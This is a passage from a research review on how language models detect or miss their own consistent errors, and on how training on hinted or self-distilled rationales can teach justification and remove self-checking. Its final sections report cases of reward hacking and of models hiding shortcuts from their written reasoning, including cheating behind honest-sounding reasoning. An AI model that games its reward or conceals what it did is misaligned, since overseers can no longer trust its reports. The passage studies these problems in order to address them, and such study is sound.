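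Screening at the end of a task works better than screening partway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models research hard questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. Final confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure they tested did better than 0.60, because early confidence was often about a line of search the model later abandoned. Restarting the task when final confidence was below 90% gave better results than pausing to reflect whenever confidence dropped, and took a similar number of steps.

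Restarting is harmless when the model has only read web pages, but it can't restore a deleted file. Early warnings were somewhat better in command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects. Halfway through those tasks, the warnings had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

A selector can also hand over a single step of a task. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a smaller model act in simulated household tasks and called a larger one whenever the smaller model's uncertainty passed a threshold. Handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model. Qwen3-80B completed 68% of tasks alone and 81% with help from GPT-5.2, which completed 78% by itself. But handing over steps at random reached 77%, so most of the gain came from the larger model's help rather than from using uncertainty to decide when to call it.

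Each handover also changes the situations the smaller model meets next, so its scores drift from those used to set the threshold. Piatrashyn and colleagues found the drift mild, but even mild drift violates the assumption behind guarantees like Dong and Shinnou's. Handing over also requires a model that can do better. If the strongest model available fails at a step, the selector can only stop the task or call a person.

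## Whether a model can tell that its consistent answer is wrong

A model needs some sign that its answer may be wrong in order to decline a question or give the answer a low probability. When DeepSeek-V3 gives three different birthdays for one person, the variation is such a sign. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is no variation, and the model usually gives that answer a high probability, as it does on questions it gets right.

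Suppose a model answers 100 questions consistently, gets 90 right, and nothing in its internal activity distinguishes the ten wrong answers. The best probability it can give for each answer being right is then 90%. It should answer all 100 questions, and make all ten errors, if the penalty for an error is less than nine times the reward for a right answer. With a larger penalty, it should decline all 100 and lose the 90 right answers. Training a model to decline or to state probabilities can therefore catch consistent errors only if the model's internal activity differs when it makes them.

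### Predicting failure before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence that models can predict some of their own failures. Their 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), which later became a common selector score. The researchers also trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly.

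They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". A question the model always missed therefore appeared 30 times as "I don't know". The table shows how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it usually got right from the rest (AUROC):

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python |
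|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia taught the model something about its limits, but this helped only modestly with stories, code and school maths. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer. They compared two models with different pretraining data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

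Judging an answer the model had written itself was harder, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. On short questions, it helped to show the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them. But if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, all five samples would match and would seem to confirm the error.

### Signs of error in hidden states

Other researchers look for signs of error in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They train a probe on the hidden states from right and wrong answers, then test it on new questions. Some results are strong. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe that read only the question separated questions the model knew from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. Its AUROC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for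 Gemma-4-31B. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 when using prompt length alone.

Both tests mix errors where the model repeats the same wrong answer with errors where its answers vary, so a probe could do well by recognising questions on which the model has little information. Hidden states may also add little to what the model's output already shows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for ordinary generated answers, ten features of the answer's text did at least as well as hidden-state probes. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the model's output raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.060.

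*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why a model may be unable to tell that its consistent answer is wrong. A model's hidden states must represent its decision whether to refuse in some form, but they don't have to represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

Even where hidden states contain a sign of correctness, it may differ between kinds of question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correctness Is a Direction*, since retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. This gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the probability of the answer. But in two of the small models they tested, the directions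 for science questions and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles, and a direction learned from science questions didn't work on misconceptions.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of the process that leads Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or decline a question. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept, and strengthened or weakened them to see how the reply changed.

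When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. One group of features made it more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. The latter seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress them, and Claude replies "Basketball".

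Changing the features changed the replies as expected. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can misfire because a familiar name doesn't guarantee a known answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name. They held back the "can't answer" features, so Claude stated a plausible title as fact. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less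 famous researcher who co-wrote the paper describing these experiments.

Lindsey and colleagues present these as case studies of one model. They had to change the features a great deal to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, so they think they have found only part of the mechanism. If the mechanism works roughly as they describe, it mainly detects whether a subject is familiar, which helps with missing facts about obscure people but not with misconceptions about famous ones.

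### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model may say Chicago because the city so often appears near his name. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states can reveal such errors. They had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. They called an error "associated" if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. They chose the label "associated" because the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject.

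| Signal | Unassociated errors (AUROC) | Associated errors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, ranging from about 1% for the least popular subjects to 29% for the most popular, which users probably ask about most.

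An associated error is defined by where the answer comes from, so it isn't necessarily a same-answer error. But on these questions the model concentrated its probability on a few answers, so it would probably repeat many of the errors.

### Same-answer errors as models grow

Tan and colleagues counted same-answer errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using their strict definition, which requires all 16 answers to agree. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of same-answer errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Same-answer errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

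This doesn't show that larger models keep failing the same questions. Larger models may also give the same answer more consistently, so some errors that used to vary could become consistent while older consistent errors disappear.

The researchers then compared ways of detecting the two kinds of error, using equal numbers of each and the same number of right answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

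| Signal | Scattered errors (AUROC) | Same-answer errors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among sampled answers (semantic entropy) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The drop to 0.46 follows largely from the definition, since same-answer errors never vary and right answers sometimes do. The drop in the probe's score is more informative because the definition does not involve hidden states.

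A score of 0.79 is still well above chance, so same-answer errors are partly detectable. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model can't detect its own errors by introspection because it has already committed to the wrong answer. The probe results suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for a probe trained on labelled examples.

But the trace is too weak to filter out most same-answer errors without also withholding many right answers. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a selector with the probe's AUROC on scattered errors can catch 90% of them while withholding about 23% of right answers. With the probe's AUROC on same-answer errors, it would have to withhold about 55% of right answers to catch the same share.

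### Checking with a second model

The last row of the table comes from what Tan and colleagues call a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything, and a second probe reads its hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

The researchers choose λ on separate validation questions. Under the same bell-curve assumption, adding the second model would mean withholding about 39% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers instead of about 55%.

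Of the second models tested on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the large ones helped most. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best λ was 0.85 and AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.88. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the first model's hidden states added nothing. Much of this gain may come from the larger models' greater knowledge. But two models with only 3 billion parameters also helped, even though their probes did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own when used alone, so they must have contributed different information.

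Tan and colleagues tried this because they had noticed that models rarely share same-answer errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error. This is encouraging for checking one model with another, although the figure is low partly because Llama is five times as large and gets more questions right.

### Evidence from 2026

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with only three samples per question. In one example, all three samples gave Masahito Noto's sport as baseball, but he plays football. Disagreement between samples was about as good as chance or worse at detecting such repeated errors (AUROC 0.34 to 0.55), but it detected errors that varied between samples well (0.80 to 0.96).

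They warn that this comparison is circular, because agreement between answers also defines the two groups. When they instead measured variation in the wording and meaning of whole responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

Whether a question produced repeated errors also depended on the model. Of the 347 questions that two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, both failed, LLaDA repeated an error on 248. Dream repeated an error on only 67 of those 248.

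*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also found that hidden signals detected errors somewhat better than agreement did. Among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement across ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The spread of the remaining probability over other words had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, respectively.

Outside researchers can't read a closed model's hidden states, so they can't train probes on them, but they can compare the model's answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 people on a university course collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed less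 often, but the model was about as accurate.

Errors were also shared more widely than the 9.6% figure suggests. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

| Model | Questions it and gpt-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

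These percentages leave out questions that the Claude model got right, whereas the 9.6% includes them. gpt-4.1 got roughly half of the 46 questions wrong, so Haiku and Sonnet each repeated about four in ten of its errors and Opus about a quarter. The sample is small, Opus's result could be chance, and matches are more likely with only three wrong options. Some of the answer keys also look faulty, and good models would agree with each other against a faulty key. Still, agreement between two leading models is weak evidence that an answer to a hard question is right.

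A second model's usefulness also depends on the kind of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five cheap checking models with judges from the GPT-6 family. The cheap models matched or came close to the large judge on factual errors but did worse on logical ones. Combining the two helped little on logical errors because they tended to miss the same ones.

### Rephrasing the question

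Some consistent answers change when the answer options are reordered. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of them, so part of its consistency was a preference for certain positions in the list.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rephrasing to test whether a model can reach the right answer at all. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. Some version of the question produced a right answer for 62% of the errors, but 36% persisted in every version. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", the share of errors that the models stated confidently in every version fell to 4%.

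This is the best evidence here that models have some sign of error on questions they reliably get wrong. But a single expression of doubt in any version removed an error from the 4%. The test also covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the same invitation would make the model doubt a right one. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the confident errors that remained. For persistent errors, Kim and colleagues found that internal signals worked better than doubts expressed in the answer.

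How consistent a model's errors are also depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, persisted when the prompt changed. Errors on a medical test varied much more, as they would if the models were guessing.

### What caution on a new question requires

Trainers can use an answer key to teach a model to be cautious on the training questions. A new question has no key, so the model has to detect a feature that the question shares with those it learned to decline.

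Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to decline when its original answer was an associated error than when it was right. When trained on associated errors instead, the model still declined only 33% of new questions that had produced them.

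A model could use the type of question to tell that its answer is likely wrong, even if it has no doubt about the answer itself. For example, a model that always counts two Ds in DEEPSEEK could learn that it is bad at counting letters and decline any question of that type. This wouldn't work for a question about Obama's birthplace, because it looks like many questions the model gets right.

Declining therefore suits unfamiliar subjects and types of task that the model can recognise. For other errors it makes consistently, the model would have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving a few wrong ones. Stating a probability relies on the same signs of error but makes better use of weak signs, because the model can lower its confidence slightly and still answer. The user would still see a high probability on many wrong answers.

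Screening has an advantage here when the selector uses evidence from outside the model, such as a second model, a search or a calculation, but not when it uses only the model's own hidden states. A second model helps less if it makes the same errors, and the developer of the strongest available model has no stronger one to use as a check. Training on majority-vote labels can reinforce shared errors.

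Teaching the right answer doesn't require the model to detect its error, because the answer key already shows the error. Such teaching may be the only way to remove a misconception about a familiar subject from the model itself. Whether the correction helps with other questions depends on what the model learns from the reasons it trains on.

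## Whether reasons written from a known answer teach reasoning or justification

A trainer who knows that DEEPSEEK contains one D can show a model that answer and ask for the reasons. The model might write: "D, E, E, P, S, E, E, K. Only the first letter is a D, so the answer is 1." Or it might write: "The answer must be the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK. DEEPSEEK has one D, so the answer is 1." STaR shows a model the answer and then deletes this hint from the training example. It would keep both rationales because both end in the right answer. But only the first could help the model count letters in other words, because spelling out works on any word, while the second rationale requires already knowing the count.

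A rationale can also be sound and still presuppose the answer. If a model has seen that the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97, it can write that 8,633 divided by 89 is 97 and that 89 and 97 are both prime. These statements are true, but they give no reason to try 89 first. A model trained on many such texts might learn to pick a step and state it confidently, which works badly when it hasn't been given the answer.

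People who favour teaching the answer with its reasoning expect enough of the rationales to contain a method the model can use. Critics expect most of them to be justifications, which would make the model's wrong answers more fluent but no less frequent.

### Rationales that only restate the question

Zelikman and colleagues published flawed rationales from their STaR runs on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. All of the rationales end in the answer in the key. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something people get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer is therefore "increased knowledge". For a question about a singer whose foot gets caught on a wire, it wrote that the answer must be something that would make the singer stumble, and concluded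 "stumble". When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home, it wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". The first sentence is true but gives no reason to choose the tree.

Rationales like these get through because STaR checks only the final answer, and a model can guess that. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question raise that to about 30%. Suppose a model reasons soundly on some questions and gets all of those right, then guesses at random on the rest and writes a rationale around each guess. The table shows what share of the rationales that pass the filter would be lucky guesses:

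| Possible answers | Model reasons soundly on 60% of questions | On 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (true or false) | 25% | 82% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% |
| 1,000 (a three-digit code) | under 0.1% | 0.9% |

The filter is therefore weakest on hard questions with few options. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions produce many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter them out.

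A model given the answer in the prompt can pass the filter without even guessing, but GPT-J, the model trained in the study, often failed to. By the end of training on CommonsenseQA, hints had produced an acceptable rationale for only about 39% of the questions that GPT-J couldn't solve unaided. On the others, it didn't end on the right option even though the prompt marked it. Stronger models follow hints more reliably, so their final answers are a weaker test of the reasoning that precedes them.

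### What the raters preferred

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for ten questions each. Every question came with a rationale from GPT-J without STaR training, one from a model trained with STaR, and one written by a person, taken from an older collection. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the GPT-J one than below it, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one than the reverse.

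This result is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was sound. Raters were asked to pick the explanation that best justified the answer, and to treat that answer as correct even if another option seemed more reasonable, so they could have chosen a persuasive defence of a wrong answer. The study also used only questions that both models had answered correctly, which excluded the wrong answers that hints are meant to fix. The STaR model in the comparison had been trained without rationalization, so it had not learned from rationales written with a hint.

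The human explanations were also easy to beat. To explain why "forgetting" is the opposite of remembering, one person wrote only "Health complications." Another explanation, about Pokémon cards, was a string of capitalised words that made no sense. Zelikman and colleagues say the preference doesn't show that the rationales are human-level, and attribute the preference to the difficulty of getting good explanations from crowdworkers.

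Some of the STaR rationales in the study were also poor. One question was about what happens when people visit a museum with narrow halls, and the answer was "crowding". The STaR model wrote that the answer must be something that would give people sore feet, which was another of the options, then mentioned feeling cramped and concluded "crowding". The untrained model wrote only that crowding is a common problem in museums.

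### When the answer key is wrong

A faulty key turns rationalization into practice at defending errors. Take the school problem that asks for the number of bags of cookies, where the key has 2 instead of 14. Suppose the problem also says that there are 28 cookies in total. STaR would then proceed as follows:

1. The model writes that the problem states there are 14 bags, and answers 14.
2. This doesn't match the key, so the trainers discard a correct rationale.
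3. They show the model the answer 2 and ask again. The model writes: "There are 28 cookies and 14 bags. 28 ÷ 14 = 2. Therefore, there are 2 bags of cookies."
4. The rationale ends in 2, so they keep it, delete the hint and train on the result.

The division is correct, so checking it with a calculator would not reveal the mistake. The mistake is in the last sentence, which gives 28 ÷ 14 as the number of bags when it is the number of cookies in each bag. Besides one wrong number, training on this example teaches the model to divide the numbers it sees and report the quotient as whatever the question asked for. That habit could spread to problems whose answer keys are right.

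Zelikman and colleagues found a less polished case on a CommonsenseQA question that asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include "airport" and "train station", and to their surprise, the correct answer in the key is "train station". In one experiment, they had left some hints marking the correct option in the training data so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to use them. The model learned that the marked option was always right. On Billy's question, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and concluded that the answer was therefore the train station.

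This argument obviously doesn't support its conclusion. A better writer could have hidden the gap by mentioning that trains run from France and that stations sell coffee. As models improve, their defences of wrong answer keys become harder to spot, but a check of the final answer accepts obvious and subtle ones alike.

How easily a model can defend a wrong answer key also depends on the subject. A model that adds digit by digit has to write at least one wrong digit to reach a wrong total, and a program could find it. An argument for the train station needs no false statement, so checking its steps wouldn't help.

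### Keeping only steps that a program has certified

In formal logic, a program can check each step. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with STaR, used this to decide which rationales to train on. Its tool, LogicGuide, works with a theorem prover called Peano. The model first translates a problem's assumptions into formal statements and sets a goal. Each time the model is about to draw a conclusion, Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the model can write only a conclusion from that list. The model then puts the step into ordinary English.

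For example, from "every wumpus is feisty" and "Sam is a wumpus", the list would include "Sam is feisty". It couldn't include "Sam is luminous" unless another assumption implied it. The prover guarantees that each conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, but it doesn't check whether the model translated them correctly. Bad translations usually left the model unable to prove anything. A model formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because it had dropped a "not".

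Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles. Training on every rationale that reached the right answer without LogicGuide brought no meaningful improvement, as one would expect when half of all guesses are right. Training on every rationale that reached the right answer with LogicGuide raised accuracy on new puzzles from 72% to 80% after one round. In some of those rationales, the model still guessed, making a few valid steps and then jumping to an answer. When the researchers kept only the rationales whose answers the prover had certified, accuracy reached 86%.

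The benefit also appeared on a test where the model didn't use the prover. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles and tested it on ReClor, which has four-option reasoning questions from law and business school entrance exams. It scored 52.5% before training, 58.3% after training on ordinary solutions and 65% after training on solutions written with LogicGuide. Every solution in both training sets had the right answer, so the extra 6.7 points probably came from better reasoning, but this evidence comes from only 120 examples and one model.

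These experiments show that the quality of the reasoning matters even when all the answers are right. The models had to find each solution without seeing the answer, so the experiments don't test hints directly. But a certified filter would work with hints too, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model came to write it. The filter would also catch many faulty answer keys, because a valid derivation from correctly translated assumptions can't reach a false answer. If a model repeatedly fails to prove the key's answer, trainers have a reason to check the key.

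LogicGuide also made the models decline to answer more often. When no further conclusion follows, the tool writes "nothing", and in 78% of these cases the models replied that the answer was unknown or couldn't be concluded, though none of the worked examples showed this. Without the tool, only GPT-3.5 Turbo declined, in 9% of its answers, and the models mostly presented a guess as if it were a logical conclusion.

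Later work has taken this approach furthest in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and learns from the proofs that pass. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't translate into formal statements, and Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language is often too ambiguous. A prover also checks only whether a step is valid, so it would accept the factorisation of 8,633 however the model arrived at 89.

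### Correct solutions that made a model worse

Whether a model could have found the steps by itself turns out to matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues, whose work on self-distillation traced its losses in mathematics to missing expressions of doubt, measured what seeing the solution does to a model's writing. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had solved in between one and four of eight attempts. The model then solved them again with different amounts of help. The researchers counted ten words that often signal uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check":

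| What the model saw besides the problem | Right | Length in tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution's final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

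When the model could see the full solution, it almost stopped using uncertainty words. Much of that drop came from its responses being about a seventh as long, but the last column shows that it also expressed doubt only a third as often for the same amount of text.

Next, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on 800 correct responses each. One copy trained on responses written without help, averaging about 12,000 tokens, and the other on responses written with the full solution in view, averaging about 2,000. These are the scores on four sets of competition problems, in per cent:

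| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| 800 correct responses without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| 800 correct responses with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The first copy hardly changed, while the second lost more than half its score on both AIME tests. Both had trained only on correct answers, so checking the answers wouldn't have prevented the damage. The same model had written both sets of responses, so a difference between human writing and the model's own style doesn't explain the damage either. Qu and colleagues gave that explanation when they saw fine-tuning on full written solutions do badly.

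Kim and colleagues argue that the responses were short and confident only because the solution was in the prompt. They think training taught the second copy to write as if it still had the solution, so it stopped questioning its steps on problems where it needed to. But the responses also differed in length by a factor of six, and a model that has learned to stop after 2,000 tokens may instead fail simply because it does less work.

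To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues changed how reinforcement learning treats the ten words. GRPO normally gives everything in a correct attempt the same positive advantage, but they capped the advantage of each uncertainty word at −0.5. In a correct attempt with an advantage of +1, training would therefore make the calculations more likely and "wait" less likely. The resulting model wrote shorter responses and scored lower than one trained with ordinary GRPO, though the drop was smaller than with self-distillation. The researchers suggest that the ten words miss other ways of expressing doubt. The test shows that suppressing these words can lower scores, but because it also shortened the responses, length may explain part of the drop.

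### What "wait" does for a model

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, made the opposite change, adding doubt to attempts that lacked it. They took failed solutions from two Qwen models not trained as reasoning models, cut each off partway through, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and had the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. When they cut a solution off 90% of the way through and inserted nothing, the model almost never recovered.

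A written expression of doubt makes a language model likely to check its work next, even though the phrase doesn't identify an error or show that there is one. This happens because each new fragment depends on the text so far, as well as on any sense of doubt in the model's internal activity. After a smooth derivation, the model is likely to write another smooth step, even if an earlier one was wrong.

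The experiment used only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often the same phrase would make a model abandon a right answer. Doubt is also a crude sign of error. When reasoning models questioned an earlier step without any visible error, the attempt was on a wrong path only about 24% of the time. The other checks add text but usually do little harm if the model confirms the step and continues.

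Unprompted checks are most valuable on questions that a model reliably gets wrong. If hinted rationales teach a model to drop these checks, it could learn the right answers to its training questions but become less likely to catch its mistakes on new ones.

### Why self-distillation helped in chemistry

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when the model trained on its own attempts. They used SDPO, a self-distillation method in which a copy of the model that sees the solution (the teacher) guides one that doesn't (the student). Ordinary GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, whereas SDPO with full solutions cut it by about 40%. Showing the teacher only the final write-up made the drop smaller, but the model still scored lower than before training. Updating the teacher during training made the results worse, because the teacher became more confident as the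 student did.

In chemistry, however, SDPO had raised accuracy faster than GRPO while making responses much shorter. Kim and colleagues think this is because the chemistry questions are alike. All 2,400 belong to six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecule's weight, and the test questions come from the same six. A model that has practised a procedure many times gains little from checking whether that procedure is the right one. The mathematics set has about 14,000 different problems, and the tests use other problems.

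They checked this idea by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even in training. On new problems, SDPO did worst when it had trained on the fewest problems, and it never matched the original model. So a high training score can hide the loss, which appears only on questions unlike the ones the model practised. The researchers didn't give the chemistry model unfamiliar kinds of chemistry question, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

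These findings don't contradict the gains that Zelikman and colleagues reported for STaR. The model they trained, GPT-J, wrote rationales of two or three sentences and had no habit of checking its work that training could remove. STaR's hint is also much smaller, because it gives only the answer, without a derivation. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, the model kept nearly all of its uncertainty words when it saw only the final write-up, and a bare answer contains even less to copy. But they didn't test a bare answer, and a small hint leaves the model more room to invent a poor justification.

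Trainers can reduce the risk by showing the model only as much of the solution as it needs and also having it practise without the hint, as Qu and colleagues did. They should also test the model on new kinds of question, because a model that has stopped checking its work can still produce correct final answers and valid proofs.

### Penalising what a model admits

A trainer worried about bad rationales might score the writing itself, for example by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a guess or a shortcut. Google accidentally did something similar in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut the trainers didn't intend, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this episode as an example of why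 the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention its hacking less often.

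If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

A model's reasoning can also stop matching its actions even when training doesn't penalise particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with a KL penalty, which is commonly added to keep a model's writing close to what it produced before training, learned to cheat on its tasks while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them. This is probably because the penalty favoured text that sounded like the original model's and the reward favoured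 cheating, so honest-sounding reasoning followed by a cheat satisfied both.

The same could happen with rationales for questions a model reliably gets wrong. If trainers reward reasoning that looks careful, the easiest way to earn the reward may be to describe a careful count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK that the model never made.

### A separate reward for an honest report

OpenAI researchers tried to avoid this conflict by separating the answer from the account of how the model produced it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a model respond to a task and then write a "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score had no effect on the reward for the answer.

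Suppose a model earns 1 point for a successful shortcut. If it loses 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut, it scores higher by keeping quiet, so training favours silence. Now suppose there is no such penalty, but an honest confession earns another point and a dishonest one earns nothing. The model keeps the point for its answer either way, so it earns 2 points in total if it admits the shortcut and 1 if it denies it.

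Rewarding a model for honest confessions works only if the judge can usually tell them from false ones. Otherwise, training could reward confessions that are merely convincing, just as preference training can reward merely convincing answers. Joglekar and colleagues assume that admitting a fault is generally easier for the model than keeping up a false story, and they find some support for this, especially with serious misbehaviour. After training, GPT-5 Thinking often confessed when it had lied or left out a failing in its main answer, though training improved its honesty only modestly.

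On a question the model reliably gets wrong, a confession could reveal that the model made up a step, for example by admitting that it never spelled out DEEPSEEK. A confession couldn't reveal a misconception, because a model whose internal activity gives no sign of the error would honestly report that its answer is right. It also wouldn't expose reasoning learned from hinted rationales. The trainers deleted the hints from those examples, so when the model later writes a justification in the same style, it has no hint to confess.

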